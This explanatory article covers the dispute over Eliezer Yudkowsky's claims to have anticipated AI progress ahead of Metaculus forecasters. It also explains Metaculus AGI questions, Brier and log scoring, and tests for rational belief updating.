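# Eliezer Yudkowsky's claims to out-predict Metaculus and the dispute over his forecasting record

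## Who is Eliezer Yudkowsky, what is Metaculus, and how is a forecast scored?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and self-taught AI researcher who helped found the study of risks from advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew up around his work, began in 2000 under another name and with the aim of building a superhuman AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky concluded that such a system would probably be disastrous unless its builders first learned how to make it safe, and the institute turned to that problem. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that became the main meeting place of the "rationalist" community. In his essays there, he urges readers to hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, so his own reluctance to publish numbers stands out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*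 (2014) drew on Yudkowsky's work, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with MIRI's president Nate Soares, became a bestseller in 2025.

People who worry about AI often start from Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk. By 2022 he was telling readers that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) was almost certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view because of Yudkowsky's reputation, though he granted that Yudkowsky "has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else". Studying a subject for a long time doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting it. Yudkowsky has also claimed to be good at predicting AI, and has said that he saw its progress coming years before the forecasters on Metaculus did.

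### How a Metaculus question works

Metaculus is a public website where people enter probabilities for future events and receive a score once the outcome is known. The site also combines the probabilities people enter. Unlike a prediction market, it has no shares to buy or sell. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus.

Any registered user can propose a question, and moderators choose which to publish and help edit them. Most of the work goes into the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because two forecasters who read them differently would in effect be answering different questions, and one would get a bad score through no fault of their own. The site's example of a poor question is "When will the United States collapse?" A better one is about the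 country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050, which anyone will be able to look up.

Metaculus forecasters enter a percentage for a yes-or-no question and draw a probability curve over possible dates for a "when" question. They can revise a forecast as often as they like, and it stands until they change or withdraw it. The site computes the community prediction as a median of the standing forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. A single outlier can't move this median far. If three people with equal weight enter 80%, 60% and 20%, the community prediction is 60%, while a plain average would be 53%. For date questions, people usually quote the median date, which has half the probability before it and half after.

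An administrator resolves the question once it is clear whether the criteria have been met. The administrator can instead declare the result ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul the question if the facts are clear but the wording did not provide for them. In both cases nobody gets a score. This is a risk for questions about AI, because their writers have to describe technology that does not yet exist.

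### The two AGI questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. That definition is far too loose to resolve a forecasting question, so Metaculus has two well-known questions that define AGI more precisely, each in a different way. When newspapers and blogs quote a date as "the Metaculus forecast for AGI", it generally comes from one of these questions, but they often don't say which.

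The easier one concerns the first "weakly general" AI system. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened it on 18 January 2020. An early copy, under the title Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four things that a single system must be able to do:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, at the level that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
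- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which the system uses common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

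The system must be a single one, integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report on its progress while it plays the 1984 video game. A bundle of specialised programs would not count. Either a direct demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle the question, and in a dispute the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The date could therefore depend on whether a laboratory tests its model on the game under the right conditions.

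The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020. According to a cached copy at Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must meet four requirements. It must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio as well as text, with judges instructed to identify the machine. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from human-readable instructions, average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many fields, and pass a programming test. An AI that could do every office job but could not assemble the car would not meet these requirements.

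In October 2026, Metaculus's median forecasts were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general system. Over the previous four months, they had moved from June 2028 and February 2033 respectively. For the general system, the middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Neither question has resolved, so nobody has a final score for predicting the arrival of AGI.

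### Calibration, the Brier score and the log score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. Of a hundred events to which she gives an 80% chance, for example, about eighty should happen. A single outcome is not enough to judge whether 80% was the right probability, because an event with an 80% chance still fails to happen one time in five.

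A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Someone who answers 50% to every question in a batch is perfectly calibrated if half of them turn out yes, but those answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Scoring rules therefore also give credit for confident forecasts that come true. Two such rules are in common use.

The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 standing for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever did happen. It is never above zero on a yes-or-no question, and higher is better. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. For the 80% forecast the scores come out as follows, with the points that Metaculus would award for it in the last column:

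| | Brier score | Log score | Metaculus Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | log₂ 0.8 = −0.32 bits | +68 |
| The event does not happen | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | log₂ 0.2 = −2.32 bits | −132 |

The Baseline figures come from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. The site uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit, and then rescales the result so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. On a yes-or-no question, a score of +68 means 0.68 bits better than a coin flip.

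Bits make it easy to compare two forecasters. If one gave 80% to something that happened and the other gave 40%, their log scores differ by one bit, because 80 is twice 40. One bit is weak evidence that the first is the better forecaster. A ten-bit lead over ten unrelated questions would mean that the first had given about a thousand times as much probability to the full set of outcomes, which would be hard to explain by luck.

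Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating what she really believes. Other rules can reward exaggeration. Metaculus gives the example of a naive rule under which the score is just the probability given to the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80.

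The Brier score gives a forecaster no incentive to misstate her belief. If she believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Her stated forecast affects only the second term, which is the penalty for misstating her belief and is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The log score has the same property. In Metaculus's example, someone who believes 80% and says so can expect 28 points. If she says 90% she can expect 21, and if she says 99% she should expect to lose 34.

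The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0% and 100%. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. Overconfidence within that range can still lower the log score substantially. A forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains almost nothing if right and loses another 2.3 points (in natural logarithms) if wrong.

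Metaculus reports that the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Those questions covered every topic on the site, so the figure shows that the crowd is well worth consulting in general, but not that it forecasts AI well.

The Peer score is the more relevant measure for a claim to have out-predicted other people. It is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Metaculus averages it over time, so a forecaster who reaches the right answer early gains points for as long as the others lag behind. In principle, this is the evidence Yudkowsky would need to back up his claim, but the leaderboard would give little credit for foresight about AGI. Metaculus averages over a question's whole scheduled life and fills in zeros after an early resolution.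 The weakly general AI question is due to close in 2200, so if it resolves in September 2027, only about 4% of that span will carry a score. Anyone could still compare the dated forecasts directly.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports an objection from Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo to the points system that Metaculus used at the time. They argued that its proper scoring encouraged honest probabilities but that the system gave users the wrong incentives about which questions to answer and how much effort to spend on them. On many questions, a user could gain points however wrong the forecast was. Metaculus replaced those points in late 2023, but the choice of questions still matters when judging any forecaster's record.

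### Two meanings of "track record"

A scored record is a set of forecasts that were stated in advance, with probabilities and clear criteria, and have since resolved and been scored. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) sets out nearly the same conditions. Each forecast must be recorded beforehand, numerical, and clear enough that people agree on whether the event happened. There must also be enough forecasts to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

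An informal record is everything else a person has said about the future that others can now check against events, including essays, debates and passing remarks in interviews. Around 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". Garfinkel reasonably counts this as a clear miss, but it can't be scored because Yudkowsky called it a guess and gave no probability. The miss would hurt his score far more if he meant 99% than if he meant 55%.

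The other difficulty is selection. Garfinkel says openly that he picked poor predictions and that a full survey would give a better impression. A defender of Yudkowsky could just as easily pick good ones. The main advantage of a scored record is that misses count even if nobody remembers them.

The participants use "track record" in different senses. Jotto999, who writes that Yudkowsky has no meaningful forecasting track record, means scored forecasts. Garfinkel, who calls Yudkowsky's track record "at best fairly mixed", means informal predictions, so both could be right. Bets fall somewhere between the two. They have terms and a date, and the odds indicate something about what each side believes, but a person rarely makes enough bets to show calibration.

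### The dispute in outline

- **December 2021:** Yudkowsky published an essay on forecasts of AGI in which he explained why he avoids naming years.
- **April and May 2022:** In short posts he mocked Metaculus forecasters for being slow to see where AI was heading.
- **20 May 2022:** Jotto999, himself a Metaculus forecaster, published his criticism on LessWrong.
- **19 June 2022:** Garfinkel's post on deference appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.
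- **July 2025:** OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores for their AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result on which Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had publicly staked different probabilities.

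## What did Yudkowsky claim about Metaculus, and what was the objection?

In the spring of 2022, the Metaculus dates for AGI fell by years within a few weeks. On 12 April, Leong (2022) reported in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that the date had fallen six years, to 2036, and guessed that recent AI papers were the cause. A week later, the date for weakly general AI stood at 2033, according to the blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), whose author later added "2029!!" to the headline. Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters twice during these weeks, and much of the later argument about his record stems from those comments.

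### The posts of 18 April and 12 May

Yudkowsky made the first claim in a public Facebook post about a Metaculus forecast that had shortened by what he later put at about five years. He wrote that to be "a slightly better Bayesian" (someone who revises probabilities to fit the evidence) is to spend a lifetime watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions that you jumped ahead of 6 years earlier". In return, he wrote, your own beliefs can take a "random epistemic walk", with no trend that an onlooker could have foreseen, "like a sane person with self-respect". He wondered whether a Metaculus forecast of where this forecast would stand in three more years would be saner, and ended by asking, "Is Metaculus reflective, does it know what it's doing wrong?"

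On 12 May DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. The Metaculus date again moved earlier by a similar amount. Yudkowsky wrote that he "didn't update off this". He remarked on the "strange inputs" that other people need to reach conclusions they could have drawn from "the empty string", a programmer's term for an input with nothing in it. He wrote that they had waited for "an obvious whack on the head that would predictably arrive later".

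In these posts he claimed that the news had not changed his mind, that he had reached his view years before, and that any sensible person could have predicted how the crowd's forecast would move next. He gave no date or probability of his own in either post. Whether a predictable trend is a fault in a forecast is a separate and partly mathematical question.

Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, suggested that the six years might run from 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, to 2022. On his reading, AlphaGo convinced Yudkowsky that deep learning really works, while the Metaculus forecasters needed Gato, the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model PaLM to reach the same conclusion in 2022. Jotto999 granted that this made the posts more sensible and even rather impressive, but thought it a shame that Yudkowsky had avoided the format that could have shown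 it. The weakly general AI question had been open for 27 months when the April post appeared. If Yudkowsky had entered a probability curve during that time, anyone could now compare it with the community's.

### The advice to Christiano

The third statement in the dispute is older, and comes from a long argument in 2021 between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person convinced by Christiano's essay on the subject "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2", three systems that had startled many people. Christiano found this condescending and wrong. He said that AlphaGo had not surprised him and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Since neither man could settle after the fact who had been surprised, Christiano offered to bet on any question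 Yudkowsky liked.

In reply, Yudkowsky claimed that he had done better than the economist Robin Hanson in their old debate about AI, and that his early judgement of how much AGI would matter had held up better than that of early effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He also credited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, with bold and correct predictions. He said that Christiano did not need a bet "to start producing a track record like this" and could build a reputation by saying "what he thinks is bold and predictable about the next 5 years".

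This advice was hard to follow. Christiano's expectations did not feel bold to him, and he said he had little idea how to grade a forecaster in isolation, though he knew how to compare two people who had put numbers on the same question. He and Yudkowsky eventually gave different numerical forecasts on one question, about the Mathematical Olympiad.

In another comment to Christiano, Yudkowsky said it wasn't enough to report in retrospect that GPT-3 had been no surprise, and that it was "important to say it in advance, ideally where other people can see". Jotto999 soon asked Yudkowsky to make his own predictions publicly and in advance.

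### Jotto999's argument

Jotto999 opens *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps warning that something bad is brewing and a recession may be on the way, but adds that nobody can predict when recessions come. Every time the market falls, he reminds people that he told them so. He never named a date by which his warning would have failed, so he can't be proved wrong, and listeners can't tell whether he forecasts any better than someone who issues the same warning at random.

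That is why Jotto999 requires forecasts to be stated in advance, unambiguous, numerical and numerous. Yudkowsky's statements about AGI timing from this period do badly on the first three requirements:

| Statement | In advance? | Unambiguous? | Numerical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021: his behaviour seems to reveal a median "well before 2050" | Yes | No, because he attached no resolution criteria for AGI | Partly: a limit on the median, but no distribution |
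| 18 April 2022: others update in predictable directions | Only by implication | No, because he did not say how far the date would move | No |
| 12 May 2022: "I didn't update off this" | No, it followed the news | No, because nobody can inspect his earlier belief | No |

Three statements would also be far too few to meet the fourth requirement, even if all of them had been precise.

Jotto999 also responds to excuses he has heard, including that Yudkowsky may not have time to forecast. He replies that Yudkowsky himself raised the subject of relative accuracy, in the field he considers the most important of the age, and evidently follows the news already. In the comments, Jotto999 pointed out that entering a forecast only requires dragging a few sliders on the question page, and that Yudkowsky could make the curve as wide as he liked. Even a confidence interval (a range of dates with a stated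 probability of containing the right one) posted somewhere other than Metaculus would have been a big improvement, because other people could copy it down and score it later.

A commenter called MondSemmel thought this understated the drawbacks. He said that Metaculus points were worth nothing and that the site at that time penalized users who did not keep updating their forecasts. That is a fair complaint about the leaderboard, but another commenter, Pablo, noted that the site also shows users their calibration and their Brier scores next to the community's. Someone who wanted to check whether he was really ahead could have used those and ignored the points.

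Another defence is that questions resolving within three years can't show whether someone is good at predicting events thirty years off. Jotto999 asks the reader to imagine two groups, one well calibrated on three-year AI questions and one not. Both might do no better than chance on thirty-year questions, but if anyone did better, he would expect to find them in the first group. A good short-term record is therefore some evidence of long-term skill, though far from proof, and having no record doesn't count in anyone's favour. He has no evidence that the skill carries over from three years to thirty, but he is assuming only that it is more likely to help than to hurt, which seems hard to deny.

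He also argues that predictions about AGI need resolution criteria. People assume everyone will recognise AGI, he thinks, because they picture it so dramatically. Even the Metaculus question on AGI had ambiguities that might have prevented it from ever resolving, until the forecaster Matthew Barnett proposed clearer wording. Informal predictions are much vaguer, and it can take years for anyone to notice that they never had a definite meaning.

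Jotto999 wants Yudkowsky to open a public Metaculus profile, enter his own forecasts and start getting feedback before he again mocks forecasts that will be scored. He does not say that Yudkowsky has to become a forecaster, since the demand applies to people who criticise such forecasts. He credits Yudkowsky for making bets, and he added the one with Christiano after a reader complained that he had left it out.

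### Claimed or implied?

The essay originally said that Yudkowsky had "several times claimed" to have a great forecasting record. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI timelines, called this an unfair exaggeration. From the opening lines, he expected to see a post in which Yudkowsky boasted of a better record than Metaculus, which he would have dismissed with contempt. He found the remarks Jotto999 quoted much more reasonable.

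Kokotajlo argued that someone can think he understands a subject better than the crowd without thinking he has a record to prove it. He himself believed his AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but that he would do worse than the site on most other topics and had hardly any track record. He didn't expect anyone to take his word for it, and he thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

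He also thought Yudkowsky was right about Gato. DeepMind had built it from components that researchers had published over the previous few years, so forecasters should have moved sooner. David Johnston, who had a forecast on the question, said he had doubted that any laboratory would be interested in building one system for both language and video games, as the question requires. He therefore thought the question might resolve long after the technology was ready. His forecast had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 after Gato removed most of that doubt.

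His account makes the May post somewhat less convincing. A forecaster could have been as impressed by deep learning as Yudkowsky was and still have had good reason to change his date that day, because the question is about a particular demonstration. Yudkowsky never said what date he would have given for that demonstration, and he might have changed it too.

Jotto999 accepted Kokotajlo's criticism of the wording, crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied". He still thought Yudkowsky had heavily implied it, especially in his comments to Christiano. The original word was more accurate than this retreat suggests, because when Yudkowsky told Christiano how to start producing "a track record like this", he was talking about his own successes along with those of Hassabis and Amodei. Yudkowsky did claim informally to have a good record, though he never claimed that it had been scored.

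Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gave the most modest reading of the Metaculus posts, which was that Yudkowsky had called one estimate wrong on one unusually hard question. He argued that a physicist could reasonably disagree with Metaculus about a technology that depends on physics without claiming to forecast better than the site in general. Bensinger wanted the field to contain many people with incompatible views of this kind, each based on the person's own model of how AI works. He did not ask for Yudkowsky to get public credit, and at first he said that Yudkowsky had failed to state his view before the Metaculus estimate moved. He then corrected himself, citing Yudkowsky's December 2021 remark about a median "well before 2050". By Bensinger's account, the Metaculus estimate for the harder AGI question had moved from 2052 to 2035 after that remark.

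That remark is weak evidence that Yudkowsky was on the early side. "Well before 2050" could describe a median of 2030 or one of 2040. If it was 2040, the crowd's date was already earlier than his by May 2022. Bensinger himself called for only a small update.

Christiano said that Bensinger's account was unreasonable because it left out how Yudkowsky treats people who disagree with him. He cited the line about being caught flatfooted and an essay in which Yudkowsky had called a rival method of forecasting AGI "the trick that never works". Christiano argued that a critic who says a method doesn't work should name one that works better and be willing to test the two against each other. In his view, Yudkowsky had repeatedly claimed to predict better than other people and had used this as a reason to dismiss their arguments. Christiano did not claim to be an exceptional forecaster himself, but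 he thought Yudkowsky was a mediocre and overconfident one.

Christiano has the stronger case. The April and May posts alone could just about support Bensinger's reading that Yudkowsky was quibbling about one question, although Yudkowsky's description of "a slightly better Bayesian" who spends an "entire life" waiting for others to catch up suggests a broader claim. Bensinger's reading does not fit the comments to Christiano, where Yudkowsky discussed Go, language models and protein folding, and sorted people by whether such events had surprised them.

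Bensinger had a stronger case against Jotto999's language elsewhere. On Twitter, Jotto999 had written that Yudkowsky was "conning people" each time he said he had seen a development coming, and had promised to concede if Yudkowsky beat the Metaculus community "by the landslide he claims". Yudkowsky does not claim a landslide in any of the remarks that Jotto999 quotes in his essay. Jotto999 explained that by "conning" he meant acting like a pundit, not deliberately lying, but readers could hardly have guessed that from the word.

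### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under the essay. He pointed out that in April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three more years. The question implied that the forecast date would move earlier again within that time, and it did within a month. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one", and scolded Jotto999 for not mentioning it. He regretted only that he had once again understated his position.

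Eli Tyre, another LessWrong user, replied that this missed the argument of the essay. He argued that if the Metaculus date had stayed where it was for three years, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question, though more likely he and everyone else would have forgotten the post. A person who drops twenty such hints, ten of which come true, can later cite the ten successes, and no one will remember to ask about the other ten. Tyre took no position on whether such remarks should count towards a person's record at all, but he objected to treating one as strong evidence if no one would have noticed its failure.

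A commenter called artifex raised a different objection, that even if Yudkowsky had made the prediction, most Metaculus users would have made it too, because the date moves around so much. To illustrate, artifex gave an 80% chance that the date on the general AI question would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later at some point in the same period. Both happened, as the community's date went from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and was back to March 2038 when artifex reported the result. A forecaster who was certain the date would move five years earlier would have gained only 0.32 bits in log score over one who gave it an 80% chance.

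Jotto999 added that Yudkowsky had counted a change in the crowd's opinion as if it were the event being forecast. Until the question resolves, a crowd's move towards someone's view could itself be a mistake.

The next few years gave some support to each of them. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported in March that the forecast date for weakly general AI was a little over two years away. The timeline had kept shortening well after Gato, as Yudkowsky's April post implied it would. But 2025 passed without the question resolving, and in October 2026 the median was September 2027. The community had moved in the direction Yudkowsky expected, but further than it later thought right. Yudkowsky gave no date, so nobody can tell whether his forecast would have been more accurate.

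### Two ideas of a good forecaster

MondSemmel thought the two sides were judging by different standards. Yudkowsky wants people to understand the world accurately and make good decisions, whether or not anyone else can check. Jotto999 comes from a community that gives people credit for a belief once they have stated it as a number and let others score it. MondSemmel argued that Yudkowsky has done very well by the first standard, since he took the risks of AI seriously decades before most people and founded a community around the problem.

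Jotto999 said that Yudkowsky had been a big influence on him and agreed that these were great achievements, but denied that they measure forecasting accuracy. He compared Yudkowsky to Elon Musk, who has built extraordinary companies but is notorious for missing his own predicted dates, often in his own field. He also asked how people could know they were being good Bayesians without keeping score. People who revise their beliefs badly usually feel just as sensible as people who revise them well.

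Bensinger replied that people reason about the future mostly by asking how well an idea fits what they already know, and that they could not rely on recorded predictions alone. If influential people in the field had made a hundred scored predictions about AI benchmarks over the previous ten years, he would treat them as perhaps 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well those people reason about AGI. He also complained of a double standard, because Jotto999 had refused to count Yudkowsky's informal successes but had shared Garfinkel's post, which lists informal failures. Jotto999 answered that Garfinkel's list wasn't a scored record either, but that it is fair to bring up someone's apparent mistakes when he tells the public he has been anticipating events well.

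Bensinger also shared and endorsed a summary by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, another member of the community. She held that precise forecasting suits only a small share of problems, often not the most important ones, and that a person can have a valuable understanding of a subject without being able to make narrow predictions about it. She also held that precise forecasts are much harder to fake than other kinds, and that it is a mistake to give people credit for vague predictions after the fact. The two sides therefore disagree less than the tone of the thread suggests. Yudkowsky may well have valuable beliefs that he can't easily express as dates, but other people can't confirm that those beliefs were more accurate than the Metaculus median, as he claimed in April and May 2022.

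### Which charge survives

The charges that Yudkowsky boasted of a scored record and that he was running a con both fail. Jotto999's argument also doesn't show that Yudkowsky was wrong about AI, since someone who refuses to give numbers could just as easily have a good forecast as a bad one.

A narrower criticism holds up, which is that Yudkowsky presented himself as a better predictor than people who had put their forecasts on record, used this to discount their views, and kept his own forecasts in a form that nobody could compare with theirs. His reply about the April post does not answer this criticism, because the proof he offered was another unscored remark. The criticism is stronger because he had himself asked Christiano to make predictions publicly and in advance.

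David Manheim, in a later review of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, agreed with its main point but thought it focused far too much on Yudkowsky. He wrote that few people in the rationalist community have a significant forecasting record, and that plenty of them hold strong opinions that forecasters implicitly dispute. That is true, but Jotto999 did not object to people holding such opinions. Kokotajlo, who had no record either, also said he believed he could beat the typical Metaculus forecast on AGI, but he told outsiders that they could reasonably go with Metaculus instead.

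## Does a forecast that keeps moving in one direction show bad forecasting?

Yudkowsky's jibe about people who update in predictable directions rests on the theorem that a rational forecaster cannot expect her own probability to move in a particular direction. If she is sure that next month's news will raise her estimate, she already has reason to raise it now.

He explained the rule in an essay of August 2007, "Conservation of Expected Evidence". Let H be a hypothesis and E some evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

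P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of the two probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. His example is the witch trials, where accusers treated both fear and calm as proof of a woman's guilt. If fear raises the probability of guilt, calm has to lower it. According to a LessWrong summary of the essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a rational person can look for evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it.

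A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) uses this property to check how forecasts of a single event change as the event approaches. Successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so a rise last month doesn't help predict next month's change.

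### Why a median date can drift

The theorem covers the probability of a fixed event, such as "AGI by 2040", and the mean of a forecaster's distribution over dates. It does not quite cover the median, the figure people usually quote from Metaculus. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2060. Next year she will see an experimental result that is equally likely to raise her probability for 2030 to 60% or lower it to 20%.

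| | Chance of 2030 | Mean date | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 2048 | 2060 |
| After an encouraging result | 60% | 2042 | 2030 |
| After a discouraging result | 20% | 2054 | 2060 |
| Average of the two | 40% | 2048 | 2045 |

On average, her probability and her mean date do not change. Her median can only stay the same or move earlier, and she should expect it to move fifteen years earlier, even though she has made no mistake. Real distributions are smoother than this one, so the effect is usually smaller. Foster and Stine avoid the problem by fixing a threshold, which here would be a calendar year, and tracking the probability that the outcome falls below it. For a rational forecaster, that probability is a martingale whatever the shape of her distribution.

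### Innocent moves in one direction

Even a mean date can move one way for years without any error. Suppose the forecaster's mean date is 2045 and she sees a 20% chance of a breakthrough this year, which would bring the date forward ten years. For the average to stay at 2045, a year without the breakthrough has to push the date back by 2.5 years:

0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (+2.5) = 0

If the odds are the same every year, there is about an even chance (0.8³ = 51%) that her date moves later three years in a row, by 7.5 years in total. A breakthrough in the fourth year would then move it ten years earlier at once. Each of these updates would be correct, even though an onlooker might think she had drifted the wrong way and then panicked. A sudden ten-year drop therefore doesn't prove, on its own, that someone forecast badly.

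A sound forecast can also be more likely to move earlier than later. Suppose that each year, steady progress has an 80% chance and brings the forecast date forward by 2.5 years, while a stall would push it back by ten. The date then has a 41% chance of moving earlier four years in a row. Someone who always predicts "earlier" will be right four times in five, but he has no edge over the forecaster, because the rare move later is four times as large. To show that she is making an error, he would have to show that the moves don't average out to zero over many cases.

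### A test for irrational updating

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the theorem into a test that works without knowing what the forecaster learned. Let π be her probability for a yes-or-no event. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes in π. Her uncertainty at any moment is π(1 − π), which is greatest at 50% and zero once she is certain. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If she goes from π to π′ in one step, the movement minus the reduction is

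(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

Since she expects π′ to equal π on average, the right side averages zero.

One of their examples is a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has an even chance of making one in each of the three remaining weeks, an observer should update as follows:

| What happens | Chance | Observer's probability of a win | Movement |
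|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffe in week 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 → 0 | 1/64 |
| Gaffe in week 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 → 1/4 → 0 | 5/64 |
| Gaffe in week 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 → 1/4 → 1/2 → 0 | 21/64 |
| No gaffe | 1/8 | 1/8 → 1/4 → 1/2 → 1 | 21/64 |

The average movement is 7/64, which equals the uncertainty she started with (1/8 × 7/8). Too much movement suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news, and too little suggests that she underreacts or clings to her first opinion.

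Yudkowsky accuses the crowd of reacting slowly, which is the fault this test is worst at detecting. If a forecast starts at 50%, total movement above 2.69 is enough to reject rational updating with 95% confidence. But Augenblick and Rabin prove that no single series can be rejected for moving too little, because a process like the election could always have produced it. They add that other tests are probably better at detecting a drift towards one outcome. One such test, from Foster and Stine, checks whether past values of the probability predict its next change, which they shouldn't if the updating is rational.

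To run any of these tests on Metaculus, an analyst would need the crowd's daily probability of AGI by a fixed year. A series of expected dates isn't enough, because Augenblick and Rabin show that unless the analyst also knows how widely the forecaster's distribution was spread, any such series, however wild, could be a likely one for a rational forecaster. By their rule of thumb, the data should also contain a total movement of at least 3. A question that starts at 50% contributes 0.25 on average by the time it resolves, so the analyst would want about twelve resolved questions. Metaculus's two main AGI questions are still open, and much the same news moves both.

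A large shift in a forecast date can be a small change in probability. In February 2025 the median on Anthony's question about weakly general AI was October 2027, with an upper quartile of March 2032. By July the upper quartile was 9 May 2030. The crowd's probability that weakly general AI would arrive by that day had therefore risen from roughly 65% to 75%. The square of that change is 0.01, while a rational forecaster at 65% should expect squared changes to total 0.23 before the question resolves.

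Evidence from other subjects doesn't show which way the AGI forecasters were likely to err. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Those forecasters changed their minds too much, the opposite of Yudkowsky's charge. However, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AlphaGo and GPT-3 were strong evidence about AGI, a crowd might well have underreacted at first and then caught up in steps.

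### The Metaculus dates since 2020

In early 2020 the median for weakly general AI was about 2051, going by a news item that the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reposted. A year later the blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gave the date as 2036. The main readings since then, with some gaps, are these:

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Source |
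|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | not yet open | Lifeboat Foundation |
| November 2020 | 2032 | | commenter, Leong |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
| Early April 2022 | 2042 | | Leong |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
| 19 April 2022 | 2033 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| July 2022 | | 28 June 2036 | artifex |
| September 2022 | | 30 July 2043 | artifex |
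| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Leong |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | Lifeboat Foundation |
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | Anthony |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Anthony |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | Anthony |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | | Metaculus |
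| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

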